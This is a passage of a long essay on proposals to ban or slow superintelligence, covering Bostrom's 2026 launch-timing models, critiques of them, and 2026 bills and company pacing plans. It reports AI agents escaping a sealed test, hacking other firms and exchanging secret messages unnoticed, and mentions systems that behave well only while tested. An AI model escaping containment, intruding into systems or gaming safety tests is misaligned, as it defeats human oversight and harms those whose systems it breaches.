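These rates are only illustrations, and a ban would probably slow them. But if both improvements took twice as long, the cost would still fall to about $10,000 after 25 years. Progress may stop long before then, though the human brain shows that general intelligence doesn't need much power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so twenty years of growing up and learning take roughly as much energy as four months of electricity for an American home.

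Governments would therefore have to monitor more and more computers, eventually nearly everyone's. The alternative would be to restrict research on chips and algorithms, as MIRI's draft treaty would, for as long as the ban lasted. Narrow AI depends on the same research, so people would lose some of the benefits that were supposed to make the ban bearable.

Supporters of a permanent ban can reply that other restraints have lasted for decades even as the technology became easier. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Uranium enrichment has become much easier to hide, because modern centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity older plants needed, and Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Inspectors gained wider powers in the 1990s after missing much of Iraq's secret programme. The system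 still failed to stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons well despite that failure, but a single failure of a ban on superintelligence might be total.

The ban on biological weapons has fared worse, since the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in spite of it. It has also become easier to break. In 2017 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 using mail-order DNA. Few governments seem to want biological weapons, which are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them. This lack of interest has probably protected people more than the treaty has.

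The restraint on human cloning has held best. Scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, but there is still no known human clone. The related restraint on editing the genes that children inherit failed that same year, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The breach harmed a few people at most, and governments could respond afterwards, which they might not be able to do with superintelligence.

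The ban on human cloning has rarely been broken because hardly anyone wants to clone a person, while many people want a superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would be much easier to keep if they stopped wanting it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggested that a proof that alignment is impossible would help, because nobody wants to build an AI they know will be unaligned. But people kept trying to build perpetual motion machines long after physicists had explained why they couldn't work. Someone who wrongly thought he had found an exception to Yampolskiy's rule could kill everyone, whereas those inventors lost only their time and savings.

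## 2026: counting the deaths that delay would cost

Many people want a superintelligence because they don't want to die. Max More used deaths from ageing as an argument against Bill Joy in 2000. Nick Bostrom turned the same argument into a fable in 2005, and in 2026 he tried to calculate how much extinction risk it could justify.

### The dragon

In Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", a dragon demands ten thousand people to eat every day, and later eighty thousand. No weapon can pierce its scales, so people build a railway to carry the victims to its mountain, and learned men argue that being eaten is part of what makes a life human. When some engineers say they could build a missile that would kill the dragon, the king's moral adviser opposes them in words close to Kass's praise of a finite life. The king pays for the missile only after a small boy complains at a public meeting that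 the dragon took his grandmother.

On the night of the launch, a young man begs the king to stop the last train because his father is on it. The king refuses because a missing train might alert the dragon, and the father dies just before the dragon does. The king realises they could have started years earlier and saved millions of people.

The dragon in Bostrom's fable stands for ageing, and he wanted governments to treat research against it as urgent. The fable makes delay look inexcusable, but the people in it don't have to worry that the missile might kill everyone.

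### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) added that worry to the calculation. The economics blog Marginal Revolution drew attention to the paper in February 2026 with a post of the same title. Bostrom considers only the person-affecting view, and counts only the interests of people alive now. He leaves the impersonal view, which he used in "Astronomical Waste", for later work that he says he may never do.

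Bostrom thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within about a century if nothing changes. He finds this comparison more apt than the one to Russian roulette, which critics of superintelligence including Hunt and Yampolskiy have used, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home safe. Reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

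His first model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Without it, he takes the average person to have 40 years left, which is roughly a worldwide life expectancy of 73 minus a typical age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that chance forever would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

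(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

The general version uses the yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₀, and after it, m₁. Someone whose chance of dying never changes lives on average for 1 divided by that chance. Bostrom also gives each year of life a quality, q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Launching is then better when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

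If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and didn't make life better, it would fall to 33 per cent. The 97 per cent therefore depends heavily on the 1,400 years, which Bostrom told a reader he had chosen somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate his point.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's second model, the patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion every year, and the question is how long to wait.

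Say that the risk now is p, and that safety research reduces it at a rate r. One more year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by about r × p. But a fraction m₀ of the people now alive die during that year, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − p of a very long life. The year of waiting is also a year of life for the people who live through it, which is worth a small amount, m₁, on the same scale. The best moment to launch comes when the gain from waiting no longer exceeds the loss:

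r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Solving this for the risk gives

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

With Bostrom's figures, m₀ is 1/40, or 0.025, and m₁ is about 0.0007. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch when the risk reaches

(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105) = about 19 per cent

A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall that far. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, the formula gives 69 per cent. A risk of 50 per cent is already below that, so people should launch at once. This is the simplest version of the timing model, since it counts years of life and nothing else. It gives these waiting times for other cases:

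| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 17 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

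The figures match the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as Bostrom posted it on LessWrong, except for the 31 years. The posted table has 14.3 instead, which seems to be a copying mistake, since 14.3 is the correct figure for a starting risk of 80 per cent.

The wait is longest when the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. If research reduces the risk quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if it achieves almost nothing, they gain little by waiting. Under the formula, someone who put the risk at 99 per cent, as Yudkowsky might, and expected it to fall by 1 per cent a year would wait 35 years, about as long as the moratorium he discussed in 2023. But she would then launch at a risk of 69 per cent, which Yudkowsky would certainly refuse to do.

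The model also overstates how many people would die during a delay. A 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year would kill about 200 million of the world's 8.2 billion people in the first year. In reality about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of the population, because most people are not near the end of their lives. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, using the real death rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to about 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 per cent to 6. The best wait is actually somewhat shorter than 20 years, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

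### Impatience, quality and dislike of risk

Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is that people may care less about years further off. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching today beats never launching then falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. Discounting also answers a reader's complaint that Bostrom could have picked a million years instead of 1,400, since even a billion years would be worth only about 33.

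The second complication is that life after the launch might be better as well as longer, so people would lose more by waiting. The third is that most people dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom therefore assumes, using estimates from health economics, that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before it.

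For a risk that starts at 50 per cent, adding these complications one after another gives these waits:

| Version of the model | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Later years also count for less | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| People also dislike gambling with their lives | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

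In the last row, people would launch at a risk of 21 per cent if the risk fell quickly and at 48 per cent if it fell slowly.

Bostrom concludes that the complications don't overturn the basic result, which is fair when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. When it falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait goes from nothing to 29 years and back to nothing, depending on how impatient people are and how good they expect life to become, and nobody knows either figure. In the paper on his website, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that life expectancy is higher if people develop superintelligence reasonably soon, but on LessWrong he wrote "plausible", which is closer to what the models support.

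### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models described so far assume steady progress in safety research. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once an AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help them. In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 or 10 per cent for five more years, and 2 per cent after that.

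At those rates, the first sixteen months of a pause reduce the risk by nearly half. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 50 per cent, and it falls by 5 per cent a year until then. The best plan in Bostrom's model is to pause for about sixteen months once the AGI exists and then release it, at a risk of about 20 per cent. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, the best plan would be to have it immediately, pause for the same sixteen months, and release it five years sooner, at a risk of about 26 per cent.

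Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to hurry to build AGI and then be ready to slow down before releasing it.

He also models safety tests, assuming that a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone has a 20 per cent chance of failing each test. Researchers run another test whenever they have cut the risk by a fifth, and launch or wait depending on the results. In the five-year example, if nobody is sure how dangerous the system is, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In some other cases, tests allow an earlier launch. But a system that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over would pass every time.

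The advice to hurry depends on two assumptions that are easy to doubt. Bostrom chose the rates of progress himself, and nobody has measured how much a finished AGI would speed up safety research. He also assumes that nothing terrible can happen until somebody launches the system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to look for a way out of the laboratory. If they are right, building it would already be dangerous.

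The pause is also hard to arrange. Bostrom thinks the company in the lead could use its head start to take extra precautions, but he notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so one that paused for sixteen months would lose its lead well before the pause ended. He suggests that the United States and China might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

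### Who would gain from haste

Old and young people have conflicting interests, which don't show up in the averages. A healthy woman of 25 has less than one chance in a thousand of dying this year, about the same as the risk Bostrom assumes she would face after a successful launch. If she cares only about how long she will live, until middle age she loses almost nothing by waiting. If the risk of a catastrophic launch starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch for her is when she is about 50 and the risk is below 4 per cent.

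A woman of ninety has perhaps one chance in seven of dying this year. If she waited, safety research would raise her chance of a very long life by about 5 percentage points, but her risk of dying in the meantime would lower it by about 7, so she should want superintelligence launched at once.

Bostrom argues that an earlier launch is also better for people who are sick, poor or miserable, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Many economists and philosophers think governments should give extra weight to the worst-off, and Bostrom argues that doing so would usually make the best launch date earlier. He doesn't consider concern for family a strong reason to delay, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

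Bostrom considers the idea that a life is full after about seventy years, so that extra years add little. This is close to Kass's view, and it would lead to much longer waits because most of the benefit of living 1,400 years would disappear. Bostrom replies that people undervalue old age because it now comes with illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, though it isn't evidence about whether they would value a thousandth year.

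### A deal that kills 97 per cent

In a footnote, Bostrom allows readers to treat the risk as the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. As a reader on LessWrong noticed, a launch would then be a good deal under the first model even if it were certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, chosen by lottery, as long as the other three got 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would call that an atrocity, but the average person's remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42.

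The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer the lottery to a 97 per cent risk of extinction, because the survivors could have children.

Bostrom answered that he had never said a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. The first model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models include factors it leaves out. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to progress, and pointed out that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives.

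The moral difference is real for a government that fails to stop a company. It is harder to see for the company, which would release a machine it knew might kill everyone. The reader was also right that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. Whatever the risk, the models count a chance of everyone dying as no worse than the certain death of the same proportion of people, if each person faces the same odds.

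### Whether people want humanity to continue

Other readers objected that living people care about more than their own lives, since they want their children to have good lives and many want humanity to last. Defending *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thought it might be one part of a more complicated view, like a faction in a parliament, and that it was worth working out what that faction would want.

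Another reader thought the view was too implausible to be worth the effort. He argued that if people in 1600 had faced the same choice and accepted a 97 per cent risk for the same reason, almost certainly nobody would have been born since. He also asked what a politician would say if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Nearly everyone would call that a catastrophe, although by Bostrom's calculation nobody would lose any years of life.

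Matthew Barnett doubted that most people care so much about the distant future. He pointed to falling birth rates and to a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and two colleagues, in which people didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way. The study used a version of Parfit's thought experiment about nuclear war. But many more people found extinction uniquely bad when told that the future would otherwise be very good. Birth rates are weak evidence too, since a couple can decide against a third child and still be horrified at the thought that nobody will have children again.

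Even a little concern for future generations makes a large difference to the model's results. One reader reran it for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all later generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19.

Someone with an impersonal view can use almost the same formula, replacing the chance of dying each year with the chance that something other than AI ends humanity's future. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 per century, or about 0.03 per cent a year. Because humanity is not about to die out, the best wait at that rate is long, about 48 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen to roughly 0.3 per cent.

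### Consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, called the position he saw in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. Bostrom had done as much as anyone to persuade him that AI might cause human extinction. Häggström complained that Bostrom can encourage people to hurry and then, if anyone objects, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does say in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy, but he also writes, without qualification, that surgery is the right comparison. When a LessWrong reader warned him that people would quote the paper as an argument for speed, he agreed that they probably would.

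Häggström's most important objection is that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks that if the average person were asked what chance of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would reject the question with contempt. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree to superintelligence, but not everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban.

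The objection is a problem for the comparison with surgery, because a patient can refuse an operation, while a superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who had refused it. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that it is useful to know the consequences of each choice, whoever ought to make it. That is true, but his results describe the interests of an average person, and a democracy would have to deal with a 25-year-old and a 90-year-old who disagree.

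A ban would also impose a decision on people who had not agreed to it, such as dying patients who would gladly take the risk. But those patients would lose a chance they might have had, while people who had refused the risk could lose the lives they already have.

### Longer lives without a superintelligence

When ordinary mortality falls, fewer people die during a delay. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the simple formula gives a wait of 9.4 years when people have an average of 40 years left, and about 15 years when they have 80. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will soon slow age-related decline by 90 per cent. They might then sensibly wait 50 years for a superintelligence, because most of them would still expect to be alive.

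Several readers thought Bostrom should have made more of the chance that doctors will learn to slow ageing without AGI. One pointed out that he had modelled eight schedules of safety research but had not estimated this chance. The early launch dates in his main tables therefore assume that doctors won't succeed. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might help, which he counted as another reason to pause late instead of early.

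Others asked about cryonics, freezing people after they die in the hope of reviving them later. By the reasoning of the first model, a 3 per cent chance of being revived for 1,400 years is worth 42 years, as much as the rest of an ordinary life, and freezing a body endangers nobody else. If doctors could later revive half of the people who died during a pause, that would be much like halving the death rate. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but almost nobody signs up, and he doubted that this would change.

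Supporters of a long halt therefore have a reason to also fund research on ageing. MIRI's treaty would permit most of this research, and every year it added to people's lives would weaken the strongest argument against the halt.

### Barnett's case for speed

Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, had argued for years that delay would cause deaths. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen wrote that preventing an AI that could have saved lives was "a form of murder". Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, made a more careful case in reply to Bostrom.

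He argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress, and that LessWrong avoids discussing this because it is uncomfortable. He also rejected the impersonal view on principle. If 10²³ possible future lives count, the eight billion people now alive matter almost not at all, and he thinks no moral theory with that implication deserves to be taken seriously.

One critic replied that delaying a cure is not the same as causing a disease. A cancer patient can sue the factory that gave her cancer, but not the official who turned down a scientist's grant. Barnett answered that a government that forbids research is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. This is a good reply, since a ban stops people who are willing to do the work. But a hospital may also stop a surgeon whose operation could kill everyone on the ward, and few people would say the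 hospital had harmed the patient.

Barnett accepted that his case depends largely on the risk being low. Suppose the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is 5 per cent, and each year of waiting cuts it by a tenth. Waiting one year would prevent about 41 million deaths on average, but about 62 million people would die in that year whom a superintelligence could have saved, if it could have saved everyone. Barnett would then be right to hurry. At 20 per cent, the same wait would prevent about 164 million deaths, and he would be wrong. He and Yudkowsky could agree about how much each life matters and still disagree about the pause, because they disagree about how high the risk is.

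### Pauses that go on too long

Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. If governments paused AI development too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another pause when they needed one. If the rules exempted national security, research might move to the armed forces, with less public oversight. A pause could also cause a recession, or leave the world exposed for longer to the dangers of the AI it already had.

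He thinks a pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who means to go in but finds the water too cold. Each time the launch date arrived, people might say "not today" and choose another. The people in charge might also usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and by then similar people would have replaced them. This is less likely in countries with old leaders, who have more reason to hurry.

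Bostrom worries most about a strict worldwide ban. He would prefer the leading company to pause on its own, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up. This prevents a permanent halt, but the pause could end before the system is safe. His formula would end the pause at a particular level of risk, which is more precise than anything in the Future of Life Institute's statement or MIRI's treaty. Before a government could use the formula, someone would have to measure the risk, and Barnett and Yudkowsky would give very different figures.

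## 2026: permanent bans in bills, slower development in company proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a sealed test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during outside tests, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

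By mid-September, lawmakers in two countries had proposed permanent bans on superintelligence, while the heads of several AI companies were asking for slower progress towards it.

### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department was running and had written rules for reviewing models. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Anyone who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government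 could force a company to dissolve.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence between their summary of the bill and a later press release. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counted any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI has to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover an AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

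The first version might have banned products already on sale, because the chatbots of 2026 can translate, write software and answer questions about law or medicine at least as well as most people, which is arguably a broad range of tasks. Companies might have had to delete these chatbots, since the new agency was supposed to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The second version is narrower, but it doesn't specify which humans the AI has to outperform. An AI will probably outdo the average adult at most mental tasks long before it outdoes the best specialist at each, so a court that used the average adult as the standard would apply the ban much earlier.

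The bill also bans AI that falls short of its definition of superintelligence but has "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Today's models sometimes lie to their users, so a strict reading could ban them too. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but how much stayed legal would depend a lot on how the department interpreted "deceive".

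Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. He said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

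Neither statement goes as far as the bill. Someone who wants a ban for the foreseeable future presumably expects to revisit the question, and someone who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right must think people would lose something by never having it.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, in the House of Commons on 8 September. Sobel told MPs that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" but that nobody knew how to keep a superintelligent AI under control, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

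ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* counts an AI as a superintelligence if it can seriously damage British security by subverting or disabling the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't compare the AI with people, so a program that could do nothing except shut down every police computer in the country might count. A benevolent superintelligence would also count, as it would under Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty.

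The draft also criminalises several steps towards superintelligence. Developers could not set out to improve an AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without real human direction, or try to have AI do a substantial part of AI research by itself. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater, plus a further amount for each day the offence continued. For a company with an annual turnover of £100 billion, that means up to £10 billion at once and about £14 million a day.

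Good intentions would be no defence. A scientist who built a superintelligence to cure cancer would be as guilty as one who built it to get rich, and following an industry safety code would not excuse either of them. When deciding whether someone had been reckless, a court would disregard precautions meant to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one. A company that had solved alignment would still be breaking the law if it built one, although the judge could consider its precautions in sentencing.

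The law would also bind the British government. At least while the ban lasted, that would partly address Dean Ball's fear that a ban would leave governments in sole control of the technology.

Andrea Miotti founded and heads ControlAI, which wrote the bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he says that more than 70 parliamentarians from different parties called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. He says they did so three days after Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned, warning that even those trying to build superintelligence think it may wipe out humanity before 2030. If his figure is right, it is respectable for a new cause but far from a majority, since the Commons alone has 650 members.

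### Slowing down on the way to superintelligence

In July, before either bill, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others proposed spreading development over about a decade. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate on its pace, and countries to cooperate. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators unilaterally.

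Amodei still seems to want powerful AI built, even if development is spread over ten years. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, he predicted that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Anyone who believes that has to regard never building it as an enormous loss.

Amodei gave more specific plans on 30 November, writing that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. According to Phillips's *Call Me A Radical* (2026), Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, which the industry immediately criticized. Some reports overstated the announcement, including Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026),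 which described Anthropic as halting development of its most advanced models.

The 14-day wait is modest. If each model would otherwise take four months to help produce the next, the wait would make the cycle about 12 per cent longer. It might still be useful if researchers could find a dangerous flaw in that time, before the model influenced its successor.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They assumed that superintelligence would exist, but they also wrote that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. The requirement would create a series of conditional bans. If nobody could show that the safeguards for the next step were sufficient, development would have to stop there, perhaps for good. As written,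 this is stricter than Amodei's delays, although a company that judged its own safeguards would have a reason to find them sufficient.

Altman and Brockman also wanted shared standards, so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. Amazon showed that this danger is real the day after the two announcements, when Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, a model that anyone can download and modify. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copies of it.

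### Miotti's objection to pacing

Miotti thinks slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one that arrives in 2036 will be as deadly as one that arrives in 2029. People would get seven more years of life, which is worth having, but humanity would still go extinct.

His "nothing" is too strong if safety research reduces the risk during the extra years. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 per cent today and research cuts it by a tenth each year, as in one of Bostrom's examples. The risk would be about 36 per cent if companies built a superintelligence in three years and about 17 per cent if they took ten. A 17 per cent risk is still terrible, but it is about half as high.

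Miotti's point is much more convincing for short delays. At the same rate of progress, a six-week delay would lower the risk from 50 per cent to about 49.4. He is also right that pacing alone doesn't protect anyone if the research fails. After ten years of disappointing results, a company following a schedule would still be due to build superintelligence, whereas a company under a ban would not.

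A ban would also take time to arrange, and pacing could provide that time. Miotti wants governments to ban superintelligence at home first and then negotiate with each other, and he admits that an international prohibition is an ambitious goal. If the negotiations took five years and companies needed only three to build superintelligence, the treaty would come too late.

### China and lost medicine

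The most common objection to both the ban and the pause is that China would continue developing AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that America was well ahead of China and would stay there.

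This objection, like Vinge's argument that no country could refuse an advance, is stronger against the pause than against the ban, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would not help the country that built it. In PoliticsHome, Sobel called such a system a "threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to its builder as to the rest of the world. His argument persuades only governments that believe superintelligence could not be controlled, and Trump evidently doesn't believe that.

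Sanders says the answer is a treaty, and that Ronald Reagan negotiated one with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is an encouraging precedent for inspections, because each side let the other's inspectors watch it destroy its weapons. It is a less encouraging precedent for a permanent ban. The treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

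Miotti would begin with bilateral agreements, backed by deterrence and the West's control over training chips. He doesn't want a global regulator. Control over chips gives Western governments a lot of power over countries that can't make their own, but less over China, which is trying hard to make them. If China refused to join, the plan would rest mainly on deterrence, which, like Yudkowsky's threat of airstrikes on data centres, raises the question of what to do if the threat fails.

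The other main objection is that sick people would lose cures. Casar answers that the AI that remains legal could still produce medical breakthroughs, and Miotti also wants AI outside the ban to continue. But designing drugs requires abilities close to the ones both bills restrict. Researchers who turned a drug-finding AI into a source of nerve agents showed that a model good at avoiding toxic molecules can also be used to find them. The American bill would ban AI that can help design chemical weapons, which might include such a model. ControlAI's draft is more careful, restricting AI that can develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction, so a tool that chemists used and supervised would probably be legal.

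### The bills in December

Neither bill was likely to pass soon. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, and Trump had said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he had also told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If the public adopted that usage, a proposal to ban superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI, including chatbots.

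The vice president, J. D. Vance, sounded less enthusiastic. Miotti quotes him telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop."

Some safety campaigners were also unwilling to go as far as Sanders. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had asked for a deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that each side could verify and enforce.

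On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the Congress that starts in January, because bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends. He also told the Senate that 46 of 47 communities had voted to stop or limit new data centres, as Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports. The votes show that data centres are unpopular, but people object to them for many reasons, including their effect on the environment, so the votes are weak evidence of how the same people would judge a ban on superintelligence.

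Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, one that an MP introduces without the government's backing. Such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often introduce them to raise awareness of an issue, which Sobel's bill may do even if MPs never vote on it.

### What would end each restraint

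| Restraint | What would end it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Repeal, since neither press release gives a condition for lifting it | A new decision by Congress |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | A working department with rules for reviewing models | Advanced AI that the department has approved |
| Sobel's ban | Repeal, since the prohibition sets no condition | A new decision by Parliament |
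| Anthropic's delays | The passing of at least six weeks, or of 14 days | More capable AI, slightly later |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Evidence of sufficient safeguards at each one | More capable AI, up to the next threshold |

The American pause would end once officials had written their rules, whether or not anyone had learned to make AI safe. Those rules might be strict, but a later president could appoint a department head who wrote weaker ones.

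Of the two permanent bans, the British one would be easier to repeal. No British Parliament can bind the next one, so a government with a majority could repeal Sobel's law in a few months. In the United States, most laws have needed the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. If that were still true when scientists found a safe way to build a superintelligence, 41 senators could keep the ban in place. The same requirement would also protect the ban from a government that wanted to lift it too early.

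Sanders and Casar say nothing in either press release about what people might lose by never having a superintelligence. Sanders insists that he is "not a Luddite", and most of his argument concerns control. He wants to ban systems that "humanity cannot fully control", which by itself is a reason to ban them only until people can control them. But he also objects to a few billionaires deciding humanity's future, and would presumably have the same objection if one of them owned a perfectly safe superintelligence. It is unclear whether he would accept one under public control, which his bill would also forbid.

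Sobel's reason, given in PoliticsHome, was that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods". Yudkowsky and Soares attach nearly the same qualifier to the claim in their book's title. But the prohibition that ControlAI drafted covers every method, including future ones.

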